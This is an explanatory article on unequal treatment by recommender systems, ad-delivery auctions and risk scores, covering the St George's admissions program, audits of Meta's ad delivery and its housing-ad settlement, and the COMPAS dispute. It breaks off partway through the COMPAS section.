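# Unequal treatment by recommender and automated decision systems: who is watched, who is poorly served, and what carries over to generative AI

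## What these systems do and how a group can lose by them

A recommender system is software that predicts what a person will want or click on and uses those predictions to rank items, people or advertisements. Film services, music apps, online shops, news sites and job boards all use them. An automated decision system is software that scores or sorts people to decide, or help an official decide, how to treat them, such as whether to grant them a loan or investigate them for fraud. Both kinds of software turn records about people into predictions, and both often produce worse results for some social groups than for others. The disadvantaged groups tend to be minoritized, meaning that society gives them less power or standing. Minoritized groups can be large. Women, who make up about half of most populations, lost points in one of the earliest known cases, at a London medical school.

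### How a recommender arrives at a list

A film service, for example, records what each subscriber does, including the star ratings they give and what they click on, finish or abandon. Its software uses this record to estimate how much the subscriber would like each film they have not yet seen, then lists the films with the highest estimates first. Such records are an imperfect guide. In *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, a survey of research on search engines and recommenders, Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2022) point out that a click may signal success in a web search but very little on a news site, where the headline alone may have told the reader enough.

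One long-standing way of making the estimate is collaborative filtering, which ignores what the films are about and uses only the pattern of who liked what. Picture a table with a row for every subscriber, a column for every film, and a rating in the few cells where a subscriber has rated a film. To predict what a subscriber, Maya, would think of a new film, the software compares her row with everyone else's, picks out the people whose ratings most resemble hers (her "neighbours") and averages their ratings of that film, giving more weight to the closer matches:

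predicted rating = sum of (similarity × neighbour's rating) ÷ sum of similarities

Suppose three neighbours, whose similarities to Maya are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, gave the film 5, 4 and 1 stars. The ratings weighted by similarity add up to 4.5 + 3.2 + 0.3 = 8, and the similarities add up to 2, so the predicted rating is 8 / 2 = 4 stars. The 1-star rating counts least because it comes from the neighbour whose taste is least similar to Maya's.

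The method depends on having enough neighbours, so it tends to work less well for people with uncommon tastes, even if nobody at the company has any opinion about those tastes. In a hypothetical service with 100,000 subscribers, 99,000 mostly watch Hollywood films and 1,000 mostly watch Tamil ones. If 2 per cent of each audience has rated any given film of its kind, a prediction for a Hollywood fan can draw on 1,980 people with broadly similar taste, while a prediction for a Tamil film fan can draw on only 20. The random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of people in it, so, other things being equal, the Tamil film fan's prediction is about ten times as noisy. The software can add subscribers who have little in common with her, but then the prediction reflects their taste rather than hers.

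Many newer recommenders describe each subscriber and each film by a short list of numbers, and adjust those numbers to reproduce the known ratings with as little total error as possible. This method has the same difficulty. If 99 in every 100 ratings come from the Hollywood audience, fitting a pattern that matters only to the Tamil audience does little to reduce the total error. Ekstrand and colleagues point out more generally that a model built without regard to group size may be more accurate for the majority and more often wrong about smaller groups. This is only a tendency, since a small group that likes what everyone likes loses nothing, and one with very uniform tastes may be served well by twenty neighbours.

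Averages make the problem easy to miss. If the service satisfies 90 per cent of the Hollywood audience and 40 per cent of the Tamil one, its overall figure is 89.5 per cent, which looks fine. If the thousand Tamil film fans then cancel, the figure rises to 90. Ekstrand and colleagues warn that a company's measurements can improve because the people it served badly have left.

### How a risk score becomes an action

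A loan application is the standard example of the other kind of system, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) sets out the steps. The bank starts with inputs such as the applicant's income, debts and payment history. A model trained on data from earlier borrowers turns these into a score, say a 12 per cent chance of default. A rule then compares the score with a threshold. If the bank refuses everyone above 10 per cent, this applicant gets no loan. Baumann writes the decision D as 1 if ŷ > τ and 0 otherwise, where ŷ is the prediction and τ is the threshold.

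The prediction and the threshold are separate choices, and a group can lose through either. The model may overstate the risk that the group's members pose. Or the model may be accurate, but the bank may have set the threshold just below many of their risk scores. With a threshold of 15 per cent, the same applicant would have got the loan with the same score.

A bank also learns only from the loans it makes. When it turns down someone who would have repaid, the mistake never appears in its data, and the next model is trained on data with the same gap. Recommenders have a similar problem, since nobody can click on a film that the service did not show them.

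The two kinds of system differ a good deal in other respects. A loan score should not depend on which bank employee looks at it, whereas a recommendation is supposed to change with the viewer. The bank can eventually check whether a loan was repaid, but how good a film is depends partly on the person watching. A recommender can also try again at the user's next visit, while a loan applicant typically gets one decision. Ekstrand and colleagues list these differences because researchers developed most definitions of fairness for decisions like lending, and those definitions often don't work for ranked lists.

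### Poor service and extra scrutiny

The Tamil film fans suffer a disparity in service, meaning that one group gets less accurate, less useful or fewer results from a system than another. A group can also suffer a disparity in scrutiny, where the system watches, flags or investigates it more than another group whose relevant conduct is the same. If members of one group file more false claims, a larger number of investigations does not by itself show a disparity in scrutiny.

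Two error rates help to separate the cases. Suppose a benefits office uses a score to choose which claims to investigate for fraud. The false positive rate is the share of honest claimants the system flags, and the false negative rate is the share of fraudulent claimants it misses. If each of two groups has 1,000 honest claimants, and the system flags 50 in one and 100 in the other, the false positive rates are 5 and 10 per cent. An honest person in the second group is then twice as likely to be investigated. If the first group also has 20 fraudulent claimants and the system flags 15 of them, its false negative rate for that group is 25 per cent. Lowering the threshold for flagging a claim would catch more fraudulent claimants but also flag more honest ones.

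Errors that are arithmetically the same can do different amounts of harm, depending on what follows from them. When a film service wrongly predicts that Maya will like a war film, she scrolls past it. When a benefits office wrongly predicts that she is a fraudster, she may lose the money she lives on. Baumann lists the case of a Dutch system for checking childcare benefits, which led to false accusations and financial disaster for families. A recommender's errors can also be serious, such as when it leaves suitable jobs or flats off a person's list.

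The same person can be harmed by both disparities. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, quote a woman planning to marry her female partner who searched for lesbian weddings and kept seeing straight ones. They also cite research in which filters for abusive language were more likely to rate mentions of LGBTQ identities as toxic. A woman in her position who posts videos about her wedding could find few useful search results and also have her videos flagged by the platform.

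What people lose in such cases varies too. Shelby and colleagues reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and sorted the harms in them into five types, of which three bear most directly on unequal treatment:

- Allocative harms are losses of resources or opportunities. A system withholds housing, work, credit, care or information from members of a group that has historically fared badly.
- Quality-of-service harms arise when a system works less well for some people because of who they are. They may have to put in extra effort to get the same result, or go without the benefit.
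- Representational harms concern portrayal. A system stereotypes a group, demeans it or leaves it out altogether. In one example, an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" disproportionately returned pictures of Black women.

The remaining types are harms to relations between people and harms to society at large. The types overlap, and Shelby and colleagues found more than one in about 80 per cent of the articles. Scrutiny in particular can cause more than one type of harm. A mistaken fraud flag can take away a family's income, which is an allocative harm, and also cast the family as suspects, which is closer to a representational one. The taxonomy covers what scholars have described, mostly from a Eurocentric standpoint, as Shelby and colleagues acknowledge, so a harm's absence from it is weak evidence that nobody suffers it.

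### Proxies, audits and proof

A system can treat a group unequally without any record of who belongs to it. It can do this through a proxy, a permitted piece of data that correlates with group membership. In the United States, housing policies that kept Black Americans out of wealthier neighbourhoods ("redlining") left differences in where families live and how much they own, so postcodes and bank balances correlate with race. Deleting the race column from the data therefore achieves little. Ekstrand and colleagues count this among the important early results of the field, which calls the failed remedy "fairness through unawareness".

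An audit tests whether a system produces unequal results for different groups, either from inside, using the system's data, or from outside, through its inputs and outputs. It can establish a disparity, but whether that disparity amounts to discrimination is a separate question. American law, the source of much of the vocabulary in this research, distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating members of different groups differently. Under disparate impact, a neutral rule can be unlawful if it burdens a protected group without sufficient justification. A gap in outcomes is therefore not enough to prove disparate impact, because the organisation may answer that the rule serves a legitimate purpose. The person complaining may then reply that a less discriminatory rule would serve the same purpose.

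### St George's, Gandy and the work before 2013

An early example is the admissions program at St George's Hospital Medical School in London. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, began writing it in the 1970s to do the first screening of applicants, a tedious job in which assessors rejected three-quarters of them from their written applications. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, Franglen studied how the assessors chose and wrote rules to imitate them, hoping to save time and make the process more consistent. In a 1979 trial, the program's decisions matched the human panel's 90 to 95 per cent of the time. By 1982 it was screening every application.

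The application form had no question about race, but the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. An applicant could lose 15 points for a non-European name, and women lost 3 on average. Two senior lecturers, Aggrey Burke and Joe Collier, took the matter to the Commission for Racial Equality in December 1986, and the commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. According to *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, as many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. The editorial stressed that the program had added no new bias to the panel's. The school had taken the program's high rate of agreement with the panel as proof that it worked, but that agreement came partly from copying the panel's prejudice.

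The school's discrimination did not show in its overall numbers. About 12 per cent of its students had non-European names, against 5 per cent at Westminster, another London school. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) explains that 37 per cent of the school's non-Caucasian entrants had come in through clearing, the late round in which universities fill leftover places once exam results are out, compared with 11 per cent of Caucasians. Many of these non-Caucasian entrants had earned the grades but got in through the late round. A school's overall share of minority students therefore doesn't show by itself whether the school discriminates.

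In *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* (1995), McManus, Richards and colleagues later tried to separate the two at national scale by following 6,901 people who applied to Britain's 28 medical schools in 1990. Ethnic minority applicants were less likely to get a place, partly because of lower grades and later applications. After allowing for such differences, they were still 1.46 times less likely to succeed. Having a European surname also predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did. Unmeasured differences between applicants could explain the remaining gap, but it is hard to see why they would follow surname more closely than ethnic origin. The surname finding therefore comes much closer to evidence of discrimination than the raw gap does.

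St George's had put one institution's habits into code. Oscar Gandy, a communication scholar, saw this kind of sorting spreading through commercial life. His book *The Panoptic Sort* (1993) is named after the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a central tower overlooks every cell. Gandy describes how companies and governments gather information about people in daily life and use it to "coordinate and control their access to the goods and services" of a modern economy (quoted in Zimmer, 2006, *Panoptic sorting…with a twist of lime*). The sort identifies people, classifies them and assesses their worth. Crawford (2022), in *Lessons From The Panoptic Sort*, reads Gandy's account of classification as a forecast of machine learning and quotes his remark that classification "always includes an assessment, whether expressed or not".

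Gandy held that the panoptic sort was antidemocratic and beyond reform. But in *Oscar Gandy Interview*, Solove's interview about the book's 2021 second edition, Gandy called for public agencies to support routine checks of algorithms for fairness, reliability and bias, which suggests more hope for regulation than the book allowed.

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum brought the subject into computer science with *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), which sorts bias by its origin. Preexisting bias comes from society's institutions and practices, as at St George's. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology, and the Tamil film fans' shortage of neighbours is arguably an example. Emergent bias appears only after people start using a system, for example when a lender applies a model built on long-settled borrowers to recent immigrants.

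## From 2013: who is shown which advertisement

Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, carried out one of the first audits of online advertising after a search for her own name brought up an ad hinting at an arrest record she did not have. For *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013), she searched for 2,184 full names on two websites that carried Google's ads. American parents give some of the first names, such as DeShawn and Jermaine, mostly to Black babies, and others, such as Geoffrey and Jill, mostly to white babies. Many of the searches brought up ads from Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records. Some of these ads were neutral, while others put the word "Arrested?" after the name. On the Reuters news site, 60 per cent of the company's ads beside Black-identifying names suggested an arrest, compared with 48 per cent beside white-identifying names. The ads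 suggesting an arrest appeared whether or not the company held an arrest record for anyone of that name.

Instant Checkmate told Sweeney that it had given Google the same ad wordings for groups of surnames, regardless of first name. The difference could still have come from users' clicks. Google let an advertiser supply several versions of an ad, showed them equally often at first, and then favoured the version that drew more clicks. If people click on "Arrested?" more often when it follows a Black-identifying name, the software will learn to show it there more often. This would be a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions produce the data for its next decisions. Sweeney could not see Google's click records, so the study established the disparity but not its cause.

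Two years later, *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2015) reported an experiment that used software instead of human users. The software ran 1,000 fresh browsers, set the gender on Google's settings page to male for half and female for the rest, and sent all of them to the same job-search sites. It then recorded the ads each browser received on a news site. Ads for a coaching service that promised jobs paying over $200,000 appeared 1,852 times in the "male" browsers and 318 times in the "female" ones. Because the software had assigned the genders at random, the setting must have caused the gap. But the experiment could not show whether the coaching service had asked for men, Google had predicted that men would click more, or other advertisers had outbid the service for women, because all three work through the same auction.

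### How an auction picks the audience

A platform such as Facebook sells each view of an ad separately. The advertiser chooses an audience, for example every adult in Chicago, and sets a budget. When someone in that audience opens the app, the platform collects all the ads aimed at that person and estimates how likely the person is to respond to each one, usually by clicking. It then scores the ads and shows the winner. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Meta, Facebook's owner, uses:

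total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

Meta's software controls all three terms. Most advertisers set only a budget and let the platform bid for each user, so they never learn what any one viewer cost them.

Suppose that a job ad bids $10 a click for men and women alike, leaving aside the quality score. The platform predicts that 1.2 per cent of men and 0.9 per cent of women will click, so the ad's bid is worth 12 cents per view by a man and 9 cents per view by a woman. The best rival ad offers 8 cents for a man's view and 10 cents for a woman's. The platform therefore shows the job ad to the man but not to the woman, even though the advertiser bid the same amount per click for both.

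Either the predictions or the rivals' bids could have produced this result alone:

| Case | Job ad v. rival, man | Job ad v. rival, woman | Who sees the job ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 12 v. 8 cents | 9 v. 10 cents | The man only |
| Same predicted click rate (0.9%) | 9 v. 8 cents | 9 v. 10 cents | The man only |
| Same rival bid (10 cents) | 12 v. 10 cents | 9 v. 10 cents | The man only |
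| Same click rate (0.9%) and rival bid (8 cents) | 9 v. 8 cents | 9 v. 8 cents | Both |

The auction also magnifies small differences. The predicted click rates differ by only a quarter, but the man sees the ad and the woman doesn't. In practice, bids vary from moment to moment, which softens the effect, but a modest gap in predictions can still produce a large gap in delivery.

In *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), Lambrecht and Tucker found a real instance of the table's second case. They ran a Facebook ad for careers in science and technology in 191 countries, open to men and women on the same terms. Over 20 per cent more men than women saw it. Women who saw it were more likely than men to click, so a lack of interest among women cannot explain the gap. They traced it to price. Other advertisers pay more to reach young women, who are valuable customers, so software that selects the cheapest views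 will tend to show the ad to men, even if nobody involved holds any view about women in science.

### Separating the platform's choices from the advertiser's

An ad's viewers may be mostly men because more men were online that day. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues controlled for this in *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019) by running pairs of ads that had the same target audience, budget and schedule and differed only in content. Whatever affected the supply of male and female viewers affected both ads, so any difference in who saw them had to come from how the platform handled their content.

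In *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, Brody (2025) reports that ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 72 per cent white and 90 per cent male. Ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached an audience that was 85 per cent female, and ads for taxi driver jobs reached one that was 75 per cent Black.

People's reactions could still have caused some of this, if men clicked on the lumber ads and the software then showed those ads to more men. To test this, Ali and colleagues made the pictures in some of their ads almost completely transparent, so that people saw a blank white space but software could still read the image file. Ads with hidden "male" pictures still went to more men than ads with hidden "female" ones. Viewers could not have reacted to pictures they could not see, so Facebook's software must have read the images and predicted who would be interested.

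But lumber and cashier jobs call for different skills, and a platform might argue that it was matching people to work they could do. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann addressed this in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) by pairing jobs that required the same qualifications at employers whose workforces differed in gender makeup. One pair of ads sought delivery drivers for Domino's, where most drivers were men, and Instacart, where most were women. Facebook showed the Domino's ad to a more male audience than the Instacart ad. Brody notes that the same ads produced a statistically significant gender skew on Facebook but not on LinkedIn, which suggests that selling job ads by auction need not produce such a skew.

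The same team later adapted the method to test delivery by race in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024). They started from the fact that Black students make up 25 per cent of the student body at American for-profit colleges and 14 per cent at public ones. They matched three for-profit colleges with three public ones that also offered online degrees and admitted about half or more of their applicants. In the pair with the largest gap, 79 per cent of students at Strayer University were Black, compared with 7 per cent at Colorado State.

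Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people who see their ads, but it does report where they are. Voter records in North Carolina list race, so the researchers uploaded an audience of 15,000 Black voters from one set of media markets and 15,000 white voters from another. A viewer in Raleigh, for example, was then Black, and a viewer in Charlotte was white. They repeated each test with the places swapped, in case people in the two places behaved differently. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $50.

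The measure was the difference between two shares:

D = Black share of the for-profit ad's viewers − Black share of the public ad's viewers

D would be zero even if both ads went to audiences that were 60 per cent Black, perhaps because fewer white people were online. In the first round, the ads used neutral pictures of a campus or logo and almost identical wording. D was positive in all six tests and statistically significant in five. In one test of the Strayer pair, it was 7 percentage points. If each ad reached 1,500 people, about half of them Black, D would typically vary by about 1.8 points by chance, so a gap of 7 points is very unlikely to be luck.

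When the researchers switched to pictures from the colleges' own advertising, usually with Black faces for the for-profit colleges and white faces for the public ones, the skew grew. It reached 11 points in one test of the Strayer pair. They also advertised three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment, each paired with a public university. The audience for DeVry University's ad was 52 per cent Black, compared with 44 per cent for the paired public university's ad. The skew was significant in two of these three pairs.

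The researchers picked colleges whose enrolment was already skewed, because they expected the software to have learned from it. The results therefore show that Meta's delivery can reproduce such a skew without the advertiser's help, but not how large the skew is in an average education ad. Imana and colleagues point out that earlier research has linked for-profit colleges to higher loan default rates and lower earnings than among comparable students elsewhere. A Black student who sees more ads for these colleges and fewer for public universities therefore gets a worse set of options, even if the total number of college ads is the same.

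### Meta's answer: relevance

When the campaign group Global Witness confronted Facebook with similar findings about job ads, a spokesperson said the system tries to "serve people ads they will be most interested in". According to Brody, Meta also holds that any discrepancies will even out at scale.

The paired tests rule out several innocent explanations, including the advertiser's targeting, competition from rivals and who was online. They do not fully rule out relevance. Black users may be more likely than white users to click on an ad for Strayer, because they know people who went there or because Strayer has advertised to them for years. In that case Meta's prediction would be accurate, at least on average.

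But relevance explains less than Meta's answer suggests. Lambrecht and Tucker's science ad interested women more than men but still reached fewer women, because showing ads to them cost more. Viewers could not see the transparent pictures, so the software could not have been responding to their interest in the image. It was predicting their interest from the kinds of people who had responded to similar images before. Such a prediction may be right about most women but wrong about a particular woman who wants to be a lumberjack, and she cannot correct it if she never receives the ad.

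The claim that gaps even out is harder to test from outside, since it concerns all the ads on the platform. One piece of evidence against it comes from Carnegie Mellon researchers, cited by Brody, who found that 58 per cent of neutrally targeted credit ads went to a greater percentage of men than women, although women used Facebook more and received more ads on average. The difference is mild compared with that for the lumber ads, but it appeared across many advertisers. Even if men and women received the same number of job ads, men could be shown the ones for mechanics and women the ones for nursery staff, and most of the objections would remain.

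### The settlement with the Justice Department

The American legal case against Meta began with targeting. In 2016 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, revealed that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude African Americans from their audiences. Facebook promised to catch such ads, but a year later advertisers could still exclude people this way. In a 2019 settlement with civil rights groups, the company created a separate portal for housing, job and credit ads, with fewer targeting options. The paired tests then showed that removing options was not enough, because the delivery software could recreate a skew the advertiser had not asked for.

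In June 2022 the federal government sued Meta over housing ads and settled on the same day. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* calls it the department's first case against algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. The complaint covered the targeting options, a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, and the delivery system itself. It alleged both disparate treatment, because Meta had designed algorithms that relied on protected characteristics, and disparate impact. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum the law allowed. The more important terms required it to stop using the lookalike tool for housing ads and to build a system to reduce the skew in delivery, subject to the department's approval and court oversight.

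Meta called the result the Variance Reduction System, or VRS. "Variance" here does not have its usual statistical meaning. It is the gap between the people who could have seen an ad and the people who did:

variance = ½ × sum over groups of |eligible share − delivered share|

The delivered share is a group's share of the ad's views. The eligible share is the group's share of all ad views by the target audience, for any advertiser, over the previous 30 days. If men and women each have an eligible share of 50 per cent, but 40 per cent of an ad's views go to men and 60 per cent to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10 per cent. To close the gap, Meta would have to move a tenth of the ad's views from women to men. Meta takes users' gender from their profiles and estimates their race from surname and postcode.

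Once a housing ad is running, VRS measures the gap at intervals and multiplies the ad's bids up or down. In the earlier job example, a view by a woman was worth 9 cents to the advertiser and a rival offered 10. Multiplying the bid by 1.2 raises the value to 10.8 cents, so the woman sees the ad. VRS could instead multiply the bid for the man by 0.6, which would cut the value from 12 cents to 7.2, below the rival's 8, so he would no longer see the ad. Both changes narrow the gap, but the second does so without showing the ad to any more women.

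The parties agreed on the targets in 2023. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, Meta had to reduce the variance to 10 per cent or less by sex for 91.7 per cent of housing ads with at least 1,000 views, and by estimated race for 81.0 per cent of them. An outside firm, Guidehouse, checks compliance, but Meta pays the firm and prepares the summaries it depends on. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse runs no test ads of its own and receives no information about costs.

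Meta also voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit ads. In a statement that ProPublica quotes from the time of the settlement, Meta promised that the system would balance audiences by age as well as by gender and estimated race. However, *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), an explainer for the advocacy group Upturn, notes that the system Meta built leaves out age, disability and national origin.

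### An outside test of the remedy

Imana and colleagues' 2025 evaluation is partly a criticism of what the settlement measures. The targets count views (impressions, in industry terms) rather than people. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, and an ad for a flat is shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman, the variance by gender is zero because men and women have equal shares of the views, even though the ad reached 100 men and only one woman.

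The targets also count every ad equally, whether it had a thousand views or a million. Meta may leave 19 per cent of ads above the limit for race, and these can be the ads with the most views. To see how much this could matter, the researchers analysed 32,867 American political ads with a total of 1.3 billion views. Exempting a random 19 per cent of the ads would exclude about 19 per cent of the views, but exempting the 19 per cent with the most views would exclude 78.9 per cent. This is a loophole in the agreement, but the calculation is not evidence that Meta has used it.

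They then tested VRS by running the same ad with and without it. Meta applies VRS to any ad that its advertiser labels as housing, so the researchers turned it on by giving that label to ads for other things, including a hair product, golf, two universities and insurance. They ran 36 pairs of ads, 18 to measure race and 18 to measure gender. Each ad had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours.

VRS did what the settlement requires. It reduced the variance by race from above 10 per cent in all 18 pairs to below 10 per cent in all of them and below 5 per cent in 15. Gender was a weaker test, since the variance was already below 5 per cent in 15 of the 18 pairs without VRS. One step in the method favours Meta. The researchers could not see the true eligible shares, so they estimated them by averaging the results of the VRS ads, which almost guarantees that those ads look close to the target. However,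 the sizes of the audiences that Meta had matched to real accounts implied nearly the same shares (43 per cent Black, against an estimate of 42), so the main finding looks sound.

Along with this improvement, VRS on average reduced an ad's reach by 9.8 per cent and raised the cost of reaching a thousand people by 12 per cent. Without VRS, the hair-product ad went mostly to Black users and women. In four of its six pairs, both of the groups compared saw the ad less often once VRS was on. Researchers call this levelling down, because it achieves equality by taking something from the better-served group without giving it to the other.

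Reaching both groups equally can be expected to cost more whenever one group is more expensive to reach. If the winner of an auction pays the runner-up's bid, the job advertiser in the earlier example pays 8 cents for a man and would pay 10 for a woman. With $20 it can buy 250 views by men, but only about 222 views split evenly between men and women. The question is whether VRS costs more than it has to.

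Imana and colleagues tested a much simpler remedy. They split the $20 into separate $5 campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the great majority of 36 further tests, this reached more people in every group than VRS did, at a lower cost per person. They acknowledge that equal spending does not guarantee equal views, so the split might need some adjustment to meet the settlement's targets. Most advertisers could not split their budgets this way because they don't know the race of their audience, but Meta could do it for them using the estimates it already makes for VRS. The experiment is good evidence that the loss of reach comes largely from Meta's design, and that advertisements can be shown to a fairer audience without reaching fewer people.

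The voluntary extension to job and credit ads had a much smaller effect. Without VRS, the audience for the hair-product ad was 60 to 65 per cent Black. Labelling the ad as housing reduced that to 43 or 44 per cent, close to the eligible share, but labelling it as a job or credit ad reduced it only to between 55 and 60 per cent. This part of the study used one ad and three audiences, so the exact numbers should be read with some caution. Still, the same software had a clearly stronger effect on ads labelled as housing, the only category where a court could enforce the result.

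### The law since 2025

The settlement provided for court oversight and regular reviews only through 27 June 2026. Unless the parties extended them, checking Meta's housing ads is now mainly up to outsiders who can afford to run paired campaigns. The settlement never covered education, which is still the subject of the most significant American case.

In *Equal Rights Center v. Meta*, a civil rights organisation alleges that Meta steers college ads by race, as the 2024 audit found. Its lawyers argue that Facebook and Instagram are public accommodations, meaning businesses that must serve people without discrimination, and that useful ads are part of the service. On this view, Meta gives Black and white users service of different quality. In July 2025 the Superior Court in Washington, D.C., refused to dismiss any of the claims and called the alleged discrimination "archetypal". The court was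 deciding whether the alleged conduct would be illegal if proven, so Meta could still win on the facts.

Brody, who used to lead the legal team behind the case, thinks that its consumer-protection claims could matter most. Meta tells users that it picks ads to suit them as individuals, and the court held that this statement could be deceptive if Meta actually relies on group stereotypes. Such a claim has its own legal test, so it could survive even if American courts weaken the rules on disparate impact. Brody also answers the relevance defence with a 1950 Supreme Court ruling on segregated railway dining cars. The railway argued that few Black passengers wanted a table, and the Court replied that low average demand did not justify refusing one to a particular passenger. The analogy is strong for job and college ads, but platforms have to rank ads somehow, and the ruling gives no guidance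 on which predictions they may use.

European rights bodies have gone further and ruled against Meta on the substance. Global Witness ran job ads in six countries, including France and the Netherlands, and found that ads for mechanics went mostly to men and ads for preschool teachers mostly to women. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Facebook's algorithm reinforced gender stereotypes and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted it (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). The institute classed this as indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact in American law and does not require proof of intent.

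France's Défenseur des droits, an independent public watchdog, reached the same conclusion on 10 October 2025. It recommended that Meta's Irish company and Facebook France make their job ads non-discriminatory, and gave them three months to respond. Meta rejected the ruling in early November, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). The watchdog's decisions are not binding. If an organisation ignores a recommendation, the watchdog may order it to act by a deadline and, if it still does nothing, publish a special report that names it, according to the Défenseur des droits' *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026). The watchdog can also submit its analysis to a court if someone who was not shown a job ad sues.

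## From 2016: the COMPAS dispute over what counts as unequal

In May 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime, made different kinds of mistakes about Black and white people. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) began with two arrests in Florida. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with a record of juvenile misdemeanours, and a friend had grabbed a child's scooter and bicycle and then dropped them. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had shoplifted $86 worth of tools. COMPAS rated Borden's risk 8 out of 10 and Prater's 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges, and Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse.

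Any imperfect score will get some pairs of people backwards, so the case against COMPAS rests on the totals.

### The Broward County figures

COMPAS combines a defendant's answers to a long questionnaire with official records to produce a score from 1 to 10. Race is not among the questions. Northpointe, the company behind the program, labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people through a public records request to the sheriff of Broward County, Florida. They kept only the 11,757 people scored before trial, because the county used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release while their cases were pending. They then matched these people to court and jail records by name and birth date. They counted a person as having reoffended if police arrested them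 for a new crime within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date.

In its famous comparison, ProPublica used data on 7,214 people and treated any medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The table calls people with those scores "flagged".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 805 (45%) | 349 (23%) |
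| Reoffended | 1,901 | 966 |
| Not flagged, among those who reoffended | 532 (28%) | 461 (48%) |
| Flagged in total | 2,174 | 854 |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 1,369 (63%) | 505 (59%) |

The false positive rate was almost twice as high for Black defendants and the false negative rate was much higher for white defendants, so both differences favoured white defendants.

Northpointe based its reply on the last row. About the same share of the people COMPAS flagged in each group went on to reoffend, so a flag meant much the same thing whatever the defendant's race. Researchers call this property predictive parity. Calibration requires the same at each score separately, and COMPAS came close to that too. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp found in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that 29 per cent of low-risk white defendants and 35 per cent of low-risk Black defendants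 reoffended. The figures were 53 and 56 per cent at medium risk, and 73 and 75 per cent at high risk. If anything, COMPAS slightly understated the chance that police would arrest a Black defendant again.

COMPAS did worse by this standard when ProPublica compared men and women. About 61 per cent of men labelled high-risk reoffended within two years, but only 48 per cent of women with that label did, so a judge who read the label the same way for both would overestimate women's risk of reoffending. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

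### Criticisms of ProPublica's method

Besides disputing ProPublica's choice of measure, Flores and colleagues objected that Northpointe had developed the reoffending scale for people on probation or parole, whereas everyone in ProPublica's sample was awaiting trial. That is a fair criticism of Broward County, but ProPublica was testing the score on the people the county used it on. Flores and colleagues also objected to grouping medium scores with high ones. ProPublica had already tried counting only high scores, and the gap grew. Black defendants who did not reoffend were then three times as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk.

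Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a more serious mistake. ProPublica's arrest records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 had a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica correctly dropped these people if they had not reoffended, but kept them if they had. This added 998 reoffenders to the data and raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent.

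The correction did not change the gap in false positive rates, because that calculation uses only people who did not reoffend, and ProPublica had handled them properly. It did change Northpointe's figures. In the corrected data, 55 per cent of flagged Black defendants and 49 per cent of flagged white defendants reoffended, so nearly half of all flags were wrong. Northpointe had reanalysed ProPublica's files without noticing the problem, as had Flores and colleagues.

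Another possible explanation for the gap is that the Black defendants had longer criminal records. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, tested this among people who did not reoffend. The odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.7 times as high.

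### Why the two measures conflict

Chouldechova also showed that Northpointe's defence and ProPublica's complaint were connected by arithmetic. For any group,

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

Here FPR is the false positive rate, FNR is the false negative rate, and p is the group's reoffending rate, or base rate. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.

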